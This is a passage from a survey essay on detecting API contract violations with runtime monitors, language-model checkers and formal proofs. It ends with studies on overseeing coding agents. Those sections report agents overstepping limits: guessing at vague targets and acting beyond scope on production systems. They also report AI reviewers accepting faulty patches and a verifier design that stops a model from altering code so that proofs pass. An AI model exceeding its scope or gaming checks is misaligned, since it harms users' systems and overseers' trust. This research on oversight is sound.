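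The main limitation of all these checks, as with tests, is that they cover only what the program executes. A monitor would not report the driver routine that failed to release its lock after an oversized request until a test sent such a request. Test suites often leave a lot of code unexecuted. In the 1,463 Python projects that Shen and colleagues monitored, the median project's tests executed only 25 percent of its lines.

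### How many reports are false alarms

Because a monitor observes what a program actually does, one might expect few false alarms. The studies of Java and Python found many.

| Rules monitored | Projects | Violations inspected | Reported false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 handwritten rules, Java | 200 | 652 | 82.8% |
| 17 mined rules, Java | 200 | 200 | 97.9% |
| 161 handwritten rules, Java (repeat) | 18 | 742 | 86.0% |
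| 73 handwritten rules, Python | 1,463 | 240 | 42.9% |

The Java false-alarm rates need a small correction because they evidently leave out 22 violations that the reviewers could not classify. The exact rate for the mined rules is 97.89 percent, which is not a whole number out of 200. Reviewers confirmed 110 real bugs for the handwritten rules and 4 for the mined ones, so the published rates fit 530 false alarms out of 640 and 186 out of 190. With unclassified violations left out, the Python rate is 103 out of 224, or 46 percent.

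The first figure is also favourable. The 182 handwritten rules produced 5,263 violations, but the researchers skipped the 4,611 that came from 21 rules they judged broken or useless. Counting those, confirmed bugs made up only about 2 percent of everything the monitor reported.

In these studies, a false alarm is any report that doesn't indicate a bug worth fixing, even if the code breaks the contract. For example, a program that fails to close a stream may break the documented rule without causing harm, because closing that stream does nothing. Legunsen and colleagues counted harmless misuse of this kind as a false alarm. Some of their false alarms may therefore be violations that cause no failure now but could after a library update.

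The lower false-alarm rate for Python doesn't show that Python monitors are better at finding broken contracts. Of the 93 bugs that Shen and colleagues reported, 37 concerned slow searches through lists and 20 concerned random-number generators without a fixed seed. Neither kind of bug normally breaks a precondition, but the two kinds made up 24 of the 44 reports that developers accepted or fixed.

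Better rules would help more than better monitoring. Only 11 of the 182 handwritten Java rules found any bugs, and those 11 had a false-alarm rate of 45.5 percent. In the repeat study, 11 of 161 rules found bugs, with a false-alarm rate of 41.8 percent. Inspecting the violations and preparing fixes in the main study took about 1,200 hours, or almost 13 hours per reported bug. Machine time was less of an obstacle. Checking all 182 rules made the Java tests take 4.3 times as long on average, but added only about 12 seconds per project. The median Python project took 5.8 times as long with the fastest method, and the slowest took 849 times as long.

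### Giving a model documentation and runtime data

A language model can judge a call without a formal rule if it has the documentation and knows what data the program is processing. Galappaththi, Ribeiro and Nadi (2025), in *Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries*, built DSChecker to test this idea. In one of their examples, `SimpleImputer` fills gaps in a table with the average of each column. According to the documentation, it discards any column that has no values. Suppose a table has columns A and B, and B is empty. After the call only A remains, so the program crashes when it tries to read the second column. If the table had a third column, C, the program would silently read C's data instead.

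No static check of the code alone can show whether column B will be empty. DSChecker therefore runs the program and adds information about the data to the prompt, such as the column types, the first three rows and the number of missing values, along with the relevant sentence from the documentation. The researchers tested DSChecker on 38 misuses in five Python libraries and a corrected version of each. The table gives F1 scores, and a detection counted only if the model also explained the misuse correctly.

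| Added to the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.4% | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| Runtime data | 43.0% | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| Documentation | 44.0% | 54.3% | 56.5% |
| Both | 38.7% | 55.7% | 61.2% |

The two larger models scored best with both kinds of information. Runtime data alone lowered Llama's score, probably because knowing that a column is empty helps little without information about how the function handles empty columns. GPT-4o-mini's score fell with any added information. It often flagged the faulty code for the wrong reason, such as the false claim that `SimpleImputer` doesn't accept this kind of table.

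In these tests the researchers had already picked out the right sentence and the right variable. In a more realistic version, the model was given only the code and could request documentation or data itself. GPT-4o's score fell to 48.7 percent and Llama's to 43.3 percent. GPT-4o made 136 requests, but only 40 concerned the function or data in question. Llama never requested data. Newer models would probably choose better, but even they can't detect the problem from runtime data if column B has values in the file the developer happens to use. The model then has to recognise the problem from the documentation alone.

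### Checking a training run while it happens

Neural network training is hard to check with output tests because nobody knows in advance exactly what the finished model should be. Developers usually watch the loss, a measure of the model's error that should fall over time. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault that the loss did not reveal. In 2022, the language model BLOOM-176B was training on 384 GPUs. Several GPUs held copies of some small parts of the model, and these copies were supposed to stay identical. A bug in the training library limited the size of updates on only the first GPU, so the copies slowly diverged, and nobody noticed for ten days.

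Their system, TrainCheck, looks for such rules automatically. It records the calls and model states in programs that work correctly, such as official tutorials, and proposes rules that hold in all of them. It then works out when each rule applies. For BLOOM, the rule is that weights must match across GPUs only where the GPUs hold copies of the same part of the model. In a small reproduction, TrainCheck found the bug in the third training step, one step after the bug first took effect.

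TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced real-world silent errors within one training step, while methods that monitored the loss and similar measures detected 2. Some of these errors were ordinary API misuse, such as forgetting to call `zero_grad()`, which clears the results of the previous step. TrainCheck also helped diagnose a broken call-order rule in a user's program. The program created the optimizer, which updates the model's weights, before preparing the model for several GPUs. That preparation replaced the weights, so the optimizer kept updating the old ones and the model stopped learning.

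TrainCheck's false-alarm rate was below 2 percent when it learned from five or six similar programs. This seems to be a share of the rules, and six programs can produce about 3,000 rules, so it could still mean dozens of false alarms. The researchers cut the rules to 100 for practical use. For the misplaced optimizer, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 were real signs of the fault. On realistic workloads, checking 100 rules typically slowed training by less than 2 percent, so the checks can stay on during the actual run and examine every step rather than a sample chosen beforehand. But TrainCheck follows only Python code, and it missed a faulty routine for saving the model.

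*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system at Amazon that does check saving and loading, mostly before a long run begins. The system compares each part of training with a reference that the code under test did not produce. Before loading a model, for example, it fills every weight with a marker for "not a number", so any weight the loader skips still holds the marker afterwards. To check the export, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero, which should leave the weights unchanged. Across three training frameworks and five models, Plumbline found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. A coding agent chooses which checks to run but can't change the rules for passing them, so misunderstanding the code does not affect whether a check passes.

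## Proving that every call keeps its contract

A runtime check can report a violation only if it happens during some execution. A proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, so it can expose a violation that nobody has triggered. To prove that a call keeps its contract, a verification tool has to show that the facts known just before the call imply the callee's precondition. Researchers call this requirement a proof obligation.

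The program below uses `memcpy` to move n bytes down by 1,024 bytes within a buffer:

```
n = length_from_file()            known: n ≥ 0
if (n <= 1024)                    known: 0 ≤ n ≤ 1024
    memcpy(buf, buf + 1024, n)    required: 1024 ≥ n
```

The addresses are 1,024 bytes apart, so the rule against overlap becomes 1024 ≥ n, and the `if` guarantees it. Adobe's Flash plug-in copied 1,280 bytes between addresses that were also 1,024 bytes apart. If the limit in the second line were 1,280, the tool would have to show that n ≤ 1280 implies n ≤ 1024, which is false for n = 1,025. This check doesn't require running the program.

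Many verifiers leave the arithmetic to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. The verifier uses the solver to search for a counterexample, in this case a number n with n ≤ 1024 and n > 1024. If the solver proves there is none, the obligation holds. With the larger limit, the solver would return a value such as 1,025. It can also stop without an answer, especially when the conditions multiply variables together.

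Loops are harder to verify because they can repeat any number of times. One solution is a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop and after every repetition, but a person or a model usually has to supply it. A bounded model checker instead unrolls the loop a fixed number of times and gives the solver the result as one large formula. This covers every run that stays within that number of repetitions, but not longer runs.

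Writing proofs used to take specialists a long time. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that language models suit this work because a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones. A hallucinated proof therefore wastes time but can't get faulty code accepted. The greater danger is a hallucinated contract, because the checker has nothing to compare it with.

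### Unsafe Rust

The Rust compiler guarantees memory and thread safety for ordinary code. Some tasks need operations that it can't check, such as reading from an arbitrary address, and programmers have to mark these with the keyword `unsafe`. They also mark a function `unsafe` when its caller must uphold certain conditions, but those conditions are written in a comment, which the compiler ignores.

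*Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (Rao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a contract can change unnoticed. In its example, a library takes an address and later reads an 8-byte number from it. In version 1.0, the caller only has to ensure that those 8 bytes are readable and initialised. Version 2.0 uses a different read operation, so the address must also be a multiple of 8. The function's name and types stay the same, so old calling code still compiles, but it may now break the contract.

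Their remedy is to write each condition as a machine-readable safety tag. `ValidNum`, for example, covers numerical limits, such as the rule that a sum must not overflow. Excluding some platform-specific functions, 21 tags apply to 96.1 percent of the standard library's public unsafe APIs. While comparing the documentation with the code, the researchers found 61 defective tags across 27 APIs, and the Rust project accepted all their corrections.

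A tool then compares a function's tags with the programmer's annotations where the function is called. This can catch a programmer who has overlooked the new alignment rule, but not one who acknowledges the rule and breaks it anyway. The 96.1 percent, which is the share of APIs the vocabulary can describe, therefore doesn't show how many calls have been proved safe.

Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust, can test whether code keeps such conditions. *KAPILOT* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with `strlen`, which counts the bytes in a string before the zero byte that marks its end. Its precondition requires readable memory that contains a zero byte. Kani checks the function on an array of 32 arbitrary bytes, which covers all 256³² possible contents but not longer strings.

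The postcondition in this example requires a zero byte at the position `strlen` returns, but doesn't require it to be the first one. For the bytes a, b, 0, c, 0, the correct answer is 2, but the contract would also allow 4. The contract is enough to prove memory safety, which was the purpose, but it wouldn't catch a `strlen` that returned the wrong length.

KaPilot uses language models to write contracts for Kani. One model extracts a list of safety requirements from the documentation, and another turns them into preconditions and postconditions without seeing the function's code, so it won't copy the code's mistakes. Kani then tries to verify the function, and the models use its error messages to revise the contract. Once verification succeeds, KaPilot adds a postcondition that is always false. If Kani still verifies the function, no input can satisfy the precondition, so the contract is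 useless.

The researchers tested KaPilot on 54 standard-library functions for which experts had already written contracts. With GPT-5, it produced contracts that Kani accepted for 48 of them (88.9 percent). Two of the researchers compared these with the experts' versions and judged 31 (57.4 percent of all 54) to be equivalent or better. The other 17, more than a third of those accepted, passed verification even though they were incomplete or otherwise worse. KaPilot also produced accepted contracts for 71.4 percent of 70 functions from popular libraries, but these had no expert contracts for comparison.

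### Safe functions that hide unsafe code

Most Rust programmers never call unsafe functions directly. They use libraries that wrap unsafe code in functions marked as safe. Such a function is sound if no safe Rust program can cause undefined behaviour through it. A proof of soundness has to cover every such program, although one counterexample is enough to disprove it.

In Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, the opening example is the library ssh2, a binding that lets Rust programs use the C library libssh2. In simplified form:

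```
first  = session.auth_methods("root")
second = session.auth_methods("root")
print(first)
```

The first call returns text stored in a buffer that belongs to libssh2. The second call frees that buffer, so the last line reads freed memory. In the C library, the text is valid only until the next call, but the binding's types don't express this rule, so the compiler accepts the program.

Static analysis can find some of these bugs. *UnsafeChecker* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the ownership, validity and layout of each piece of memory. In a test on 53 known bugs, it found 67.9 percent of them, and 51.6 percent of its alerts were correct. It also found 114 new bugs in 83 Rust packages. Developers had confirmed 45 of them and fixed 27. But it doesn't cover data races or the behaviour of code in other languages, so the rule in libssh2 is outside its scope.

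Momeu and Sen used coding agents instead. An agent reads both the Rust code and the C code, works out what rule the binding fails to enforce, and writes a program that breaks that rule. Sanitizers can then confirm the fault. In 22 audits of 19 widely used packages, the agents found 213 cases of undefined behaviour, 33 incomplete contracts for unsafe functions, and 23 cases where a binding behaved differently from the library it wrapped. All but nine of these 269 findings came with a demonstration that other agents reran.

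The researchers reported 78 of the findings. Maintainers have fixed 24 and rejected none, and the other 54 are still open. Another 25 had been fixed independently by the time the researchers checked again. Of the 33 incomplete contracts, 22 were minor points, such as unsafe code with no written justification.

Momeu and Sen also ran a controlled experiment on git2, a binding to a version-control library, which they chose because their earlier audits had found many defects in it. Over 24 audits, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported 838 findings, which came down to 86 distinct defects once repeats were merged. A third model, acting as judge, rated only one finding false. No person graded the findings, and the judge came from the same company as one of the tested models. The maintainers' responses are therefore better evidence, although most have yet to respond.

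Neither model found an incomplete contract that wasn't already public unless it was told to examine the contracts of unsafe functions. When told to, the models filed 17 such findings. The judge considered 14 of the 17 minor, while a second model considered 14 of the 17 real. Of the 51 defects that weren't already public, 15 turned up in only one audit, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a binding is sound.

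### Dividing memory between GPU threads

GPU kernels are a good subject for proof because their output often looks right even when they break a memory rule. ProofWright, the system from Chatterjee and colleagues that exposed the racing sigmoid kernel, uses the VerCors verifier, which treats access to a memory location as a permission that threads can share but not duplicate. A thread needs the whole permission to write and any fraction of it to read. The fractions cannot add up to more than 1, so no thread can write to a location while another is reading or writing it.

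A language model writes a precondition that assigns these permissions, for example that thread i may write to element i of the output array. VerCors must then prove that different threads write to different elements and that every element lies inside the array. The sigmoid kernel would fail this check because several blocks could need the whole permission for the same leftover element. If a proof fails, the model uses VerCors's error messages to revise its annotations. When a proof succeeds, the model records any new technique in a guide for later kernels.

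ProofWright proved memory and thread safety for 74 of 100 kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. For another 17, the solver was unstable, so small changes to the annotations could make a proof fail. The researchers proved one of these kernels correct after manually limiting the facts the solver had to consider. The model failed to find suitable annotations for the remaining nine. Proofs therefore often failed because of problems in the proof rather than in the kernel.

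The successful proofs also cover only the cases their preconditions allow. The model often fixed the number of threads per block at a value such as 256, which makes the proof easier but leaves other launch settings uncovered. The researchers asked for the weakest precondition that would work, but checked only that the precondition wasn't trivially impossible to satisfy.

### What counts as a potential bug

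KernelArmor, a later system from Chatterjee and colleagues, extends VerCors to more advanced GPU features. GPT-6 Astra writes the annotations. A separate check then removes them and compares the remaining code byte for byte with the original, so the model can't make a proof succeed by changing the kernel. The researchers ran KernelArmor on 740 implementations containing 1,370 kernels.

| Outcome | Implementations | Share |
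|---|---|---|
| Potential bug | 582 | 78.6% |
| Safety established | 84 | 11.4% |
| Inconclusive | 74 | 10.0% |

The paper reports no developer confirmation for any of the 582 potential bugs. Each comes with a counterexample, but it may be an input that nobody would use. One max-pooling kernel multiplies the batch index by the number of channels using 32-bit integers. KernelArmor reports an overflow for batch index 65,536 and 32,768 channels, because the product is 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest 32-bit signed integer. The input would contain more than two billion values even if each image were a single pixel. With images of 4 by 4 pixels, it would take up about 137 gigabytes.

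Integer overflows account for 311 of the 582 reports and misaligned memory accesses for another 175. Many of these reports would disappear if the kernel's contract limited the size or alignment of its inputs. The 78.6 percent is therefore best read as the share of implementations that accept some input they can't handle safely, rather than the share that will fail in ordinary use.

Some evidence suggests that the reports are accurate in this narrower sense. KernelArmor detected all 56 memory faults in one benchmark and all 14 races within its scope in another, and it raised no false alarms on four race-free tests, though four tests are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. It verified 25 of 28 production-grade implementations, but only 48 of 648 that models had generated for KernelBench.

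The most useful result comes from a test of KernelArmor within an agent's workflow, in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and optimised kernels for 11 tasks, with seven runs per task. Without the verifier, only 12 of the 77 runs ended with a kernel that KernelArmor could prove safe, though none of the reported faults occurred at the sizes the benchmark tested. When each improved kernel had to pass KernelArmor, all 77 runs ended with a verified kernel, and the kernels kept 99 percent of the average speedup. Typical repairs, such as using 64-bit arithmetic or adding a slower path for misaligned data, had no measurable effect on speed.

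KernelArmor also checks calls to libraries such as cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix operations, against written contracts that require large enough buffers and forbid certain overlaps. At first, the agent wrongly assumed that the verifier couldn't handle library calls and replaced cuBLAS with its own slower code. Adding one sentence to the prompt corrected this, and the agent's kernels went from 2.2–2.6 times the speed of the PyTorch version to about 21.5 times.

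### A race whose result is discarded

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) attempts a stronger proof, that a kernel computes the same function as a PyTorch program. Language models write the proof, and Lean, a proof assistant, checks every step. LARK models the GPU as running threads one after another, which is much easier to reason about than running them all at once. This is valid only if the threads don't interfere, so LARK first has to prove that the kernel has no data race.

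The researchers tried LARK on ten kernels adapted from widely used open-source projects. Nine passed. The tenth computes softmax, and in its last step each thread can read a neighbouring output value while another thread is writing it. The kernel then discards the value, so the race can't affect the result and no test of the output would reveal it. LARK's rule concerns which locations the threads access, not whether they use the values, so LARK rejected the kernel.

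The kernel contains a data race that would start to matter if a later edit used the value, although someone checking whether today's output is right would call it a false alarm. It makes sense to count it as a low-priority violation. The repairs in the KernelArmor experiment suggest that such violations are often easy to fix, so removing one may take less effort than deciding whether it is harmless.

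LARK is also less strict about other faults that could do more harm. Its model gives the GPU unlimited memory, so the proof doesn't rule out a write beyond the space the surrounding program has reserved. The model also treats arithmetic as exact, so the proof doesn't cover rounding errors or floating-point overflow. For nine of the ten production kernels, the proofs apply only to adapted versions that differ in meaning from the originals, for example by treating a 64-bit index as 32 bits. A kernel could pass LARK and still contain a fault that KernelArmor would report.

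### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

The largest project of this kind started from existing tests. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, continually runs open-source libraries on generated inputs to look for crashes. Each library has one or more entry points, small programs that pass the input to some of its functions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to turn such tests into proofs about compiled code. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports an average of about 1.5 million lines of proof per library.

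The proofs cover 239 entry points in the 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, for any input under 64 megabytes. They assume a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

This is far stronger evidence than a fuzzer can give, since no fuzzer could try all those inputs. But the proof doesn't cover programs that call functions the entry points don't use, or that call the same functions in a different order. It also doesn't cover wrong results that cause no crash, so an image decoder could return the wrong colours for every picture and still satisfy the theorem.

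### What the proofs cost

The published costs are difficult to compare because a success means something different in each case.

| Method | What a success provides | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWright | Memory and thread safety under the stated preconditions | About 3 minutes per kernel |
| KernelArmor | The same, for more advanced kernels | $3.58 per implementation |
| LARK | Equivalence to a PyTorch program in exact arithmetic | 62.5 to 529 million input tokens per production kernel |
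| Audits of Rust bindings | A demonstrated fault, but no proof of safety | Median of $42 per audit |

LARK's smallest production proof, measured in tokens, took more than 200 times the roughly 290,000 that KernelArmor used on an average implementation. Proving that a kernel accesses memory safely takes little enough computation to do routinely, at least for the kinds of kernel these tools support. Proving that it computes the right function still takes a lot of computation, and someone first has to specify that function.

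### Conditions missing from the contract

All these proofs check calls against a written contract. If the contract omits a condition, a verifier can approve every call and the program can still fail. Momeu and Sen found a real case in git2. Its unsafe function `from_raw` takes ownership of a pointer, so the resulting Rust object will free the memory later, but the documentation doesn't mention this. If the caller also frees the memory, the program frees it twice, yet a verifier relying on that documentation would accept the call because it breaks no written condition.

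A mistranslated condition is just as hard to detect. For simple kernels, ProofWright also tries to prove that the output is right. It proves a formula in one system, Rocq, and a language model then translates the formula into an annotation for VerCors. One of the paper's examples is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The two versions appear as follows:

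```
formula in the Rocq proof:           (x + |x|) / 2
annotation and code for the GPU:     x + |x| / 2
```

For x = 2, the Rocq formula correctly gives 2, but the GPU code gives 3. VerCors would accept the code because it matches its annotation, but a test with x = 2 would expose the mistake. The researchers checked the translations by hand for the 14 kernels they counted as fully proved, so the missing parentheses may be only a misprint.

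## What this means for overseeing coding agents

Anyone responsible for an agent's code, whether a developer who approves each change or a manager who can't read the code, has to decide how much to leave to the agent. If an agent noticed the unstated conditions its code relies on, it could handle or report them, and its overseers would need fewer checks.

### Whether agents notice

Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* with a benchmark called Foresight-SWE, which contains 212 pairs of pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review and merge) from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first change completed a task but introduced a defect, and the second repaired it, a median of 88 days later. The agent gets the original task and no hint of the defect. The researchers then run the tests for the task and the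 tests that came with the later repair.

Eleven models completed 60.7 percent of the tasks on average, but completed the task and avoided the later defect in only 14.8 percent of cases. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both in 24.5 percent. Most of the defects were easy to repair. Five of the models fixed the defect in 91.2 percent of cases when they were given a description of it and had nothing else to do, whereas the same five had completed the task and avoided the defect in 19.9 percent.

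This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because an agent got credit for avoiding a defect only if it also completed the original task, which was often harder than the repair. But even when the eleven models completed the task, only about a quarter of their solutions avoided the defect.

One pair comes from pytest, a testing tool for Python. A contributor changed how pytest recognises a virtual environment, a folder that holds the packages for one project, so that it looked for Python's standard marker file. The change passed its tests and a review, and the maintainers merged it. But environments made with conda, a popular package manager, did not contain that file, so pytest started collecting test files from installed packages. Users had reported substantial breakage by day 23, and a second change repaired it on day 25. The contributor had relied on a file that only some tools create,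 and no test included a conda environment.

All eleven models failed another case, which depends on a rule about Python generators. A program can read a generator's values only once:

```
squares = (n * n for n in [1, 2, 3])
list(squares)        gives [1, 4, 9]
list(squares)        gives []
```

The task was to reorder some steps in a library that builds classes. Users could supply their own functions, many of which returned generators. After the reordering, the library read the result twice, and the generator was empty the second time. A one-line fix stored the values in a tuple, which the library could read repeatedly.

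Agents completed the task and avoided the defect in 12.5 percent of the silent cases, compared with 18.5 percent of the loud ones. They completed slightly fewer of the tasks with silent defects, but that explains only part of the difference.

Foresight-SWE includes security holes and ordinary logic errors as well as API contract violations, and it gives no separate figure for contracts. The benchmark also cannot show that agents have less foresight than people. It includes only changes in which the original developers missed the defect, so the human score is zero by construction. The models tested are slightly behind the newest ones, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

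### Asking for foresight

Patel and colleagues tried two remedies on three of the models. In the proactive-prompt condition, they told the agent to work out edge cases from the surrounding code before, during and after the work. In the self-review condition, the agent inspected its finished patch with its built-in review command and fixed any problems it found. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed ("done") and the percentage completed without the later defect ("clean").

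| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol: done | clean | Claude Opus 5: done | clean | Claude Sonnet 5: done | clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 18.4 | 77.8 | 24.5 | 59.9 | 17.0 |
| Proactive prompt | 82.5 | 31.6 | 75.5 | 32.5 | 44.8 | 13.7 |
| Self-review | 69.8 | 24.1 | 68.4 | 35.8 | 57.1 | 18.4 |
| Both | 70.3 | 32.5 | 64.6 | 35.8 | 42.5 | 14.2 |

The proactive prompt helped the two stronger models and lowered their task completion by only about two points, but it made Sonnet 5 worse on both measures. Self-review raised the clean rate for all three models, although popular review skills did not, according to the paper's introduction. Self-review also broke some work that had been correct, and GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate fell by almost 15 points.

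Extra care can make an agent fail its original task, as in one case from aiohttp, a Python library for web requests. The task was to stop cancelled requests from releasing a connection too early. The human developer's solution didn't clearly separate closing a connection from releasing it, and neither did Opus 5's when it had no special instruction. With the proactive prompt, Opus 5 kept the two separate, but it also tidied up other code and failed the tests for the original task.

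Trading hidden defects for broken tasks can still help an overseer. A broken task usually fails a test the same day, so the agent can try again, while a hidden defect might go unnoticed for months. However, the benchmark doesn't penalise unnecessary precautions, so we don't know how many the proactive prompt adds.

An agent can also search existing code for bugs that nobody has reported. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were told which files to inspect. Each set of files contained at least one bug that developers had later fixed. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fixing all the recorded bugs in 20 percent of the tasks. On a subset of the tasks, it succeeded 59 percent of the time with a bug report and 26 percent without one.

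The models found some bugs but were weakest on those involving state and lifecycle, the category closest to call-order rules. In 75 percent of the tasks, Opus 4.8 reproduced every bug it reported with a test, though another model judged whether the tests matched the reports.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of having an agent review a whole project, using two small projects with ten recorded bugs each. The agent fixed none of the 20 bugs when it reviewed everything at once, but fixed two in one project and one in the other when it reviewed a few files at a time. These numbers are tiny, but dividing a review into small parts is easy to try.

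### Guessing instead of asking

An agent that lacks a necessary fact can ask for it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this when an instruction is vague. Its 69 tasks come from software operations, such as deleting old branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each task has 32 wordings that vary in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they identify its target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents ran in containers without anyone confirming their commands, and a program compared the state before and after.

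Depending on the combination of model and agent software, the agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27 to 46 percent of runs. In many of the other runs they did nothing. Among the runs in which they acted, 56 to 68 percent crossed a boundary. (The paper's abstract presents this second range as a share of all runs.)

How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named one exact object, 68 percent of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds. When it used a phrase like "the old one" that could refer to several objects, only 9 percent were correct and within bounds, and the agents usually picked a plausible candidate and went ahead. They also acted about as often when a mistake would affect a shared production system (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent).

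How often an agent asked the user questions depended on both the model and the software around it. DeepSeek-V4 asked in fewer than 2 percent of runs. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32 percent of runs in OpenAI's Codex program but in 10.5 percent in OpenCode, an open alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, perhaps through a dedicated tool. All these models are small or fairly old, so current agents may behave better.

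The study concerns commands, not library calls, but the same thing happened when models had to guess a people-search service's name for the engineering department. In both cases, the easiest fix is to supply the missing fact by naming the exact target or, for a web service, listing the permitted values in the schema.

Requiring a person to approve every command is less effective than it sounds. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93 percent of its permission requests. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person in the loop for systems such as deployment, traffic routing and capacity, where a local mistake can spread. In those areas, agents exceeded their scope in 60 to 77 percent of runs, compared with at most 38 percent elsewhere.

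### Whether reviewers notice

Most teams don't rely on the author of a change to find its faults, and the reviewer is increasingly a model too. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures how many faulty changes AI reviewers let through. It uses 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a well-known benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a manual recheck classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at three levels of effort. The models could read the project and run their own tests, but could not see the stricter ones.

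| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort helped, although the difference for Sonnet could be due to chance. Even the best setting accepted 45 percent of the wrong patches. Across all 810 reviews, the models rejected 205 of 495 wrong submissions (41 percent) and 27 of 315 correct ones (9 percent). Most of the justified rejections identified the defect that the stricter tests found.

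In this sample, 61 percent of the patches were wrong, which makes a reviewer's rejections look more reliable than they would be in practice. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17 percent of Django patches that pass the benchmark fail the stricter tests. Out of 1,000 patches that pass the benchmark, a reviewer with the average rates above would reject about 69 wrong patches and 71 correct ones, and would accept 98 wrong ones. That would reduce the share of wrong patches from 17 percent to 11 percent among the accepted patches.

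The definition of "wrong" is also open to dispute. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task description may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. Some of these patches may be good solutions to the task as written, while others may break a condition that the project relies on but that is missing from the description. Without the 32 patches, the study no longer supports its main findings about effort. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses AI reviewers to check every change, though the results do not make a strong case for that product.

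Comparable figures for human reviewers of agents' code are hard to find. The 212 defects in Foresight-SWE survived review and release, which shows that people miss such defects but not how many others they caught. In the postcondition experiment described earlier, programmers missed about half of the incorrect postconditions.

Most other studies count reviews rather than missed defects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that among agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, agents alone had reviewed 59 percent and people alone 10 percent. Maintainers may have looked at other pull requests without leaving a comment. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that developers adopted 16.6 percent of code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5 percent of those from people. A low adoption rate could mean that the suggestions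 were poor or that developers ignored good ones.

### Twice as many changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5 times.

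| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but warn that these measures miss many defects.

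Revert rates are an especially weak signal of untriggered violations. Before anyone reverts a change, it has to cause a failure, somebody has to notice the failure and trace it to that change, and the team has to prefer undoing the change to repairing it. An untriggered violation hasn't caused a failure yet. Adobe's overlapping `memcpy` caused no trouble until glibc changed, and even then users needed a month to find the cause. The pytest defect surfaced after 23 days, so a search for bug fixes within two weeks of the change would have missed it. The median repair in Foresight-SWE came after 88 days. Growth in output also makes the revert rate look better, because more of the changes are recent and have had little time to fail.

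*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes in open-source projects back to the changes that had caused the bugs. Changes written with agents were not associated with a higher risk of bugs. This is better evidence than a count of reverts, but it too includes only bugs that somebody has found and fixed.

Evidence on human review in open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from AI developers and found that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but weighting the figures by contributor eliminated the gap. Perhaps most of the gap comes from a few very active contributors whose pull requests get little review.

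### Twelve real reports in forty-one

If people can't read all the code, they can concentrate on what an automatic checker flags. How well this works depends on how common violations are. In an invented example, agents write 1,000 calls to outside libraries, and 20 of them are violations. A checker flags 60 percent of the violations and 3 percent of the correct calls.

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
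|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct calls | 29 | 951 | 980 |
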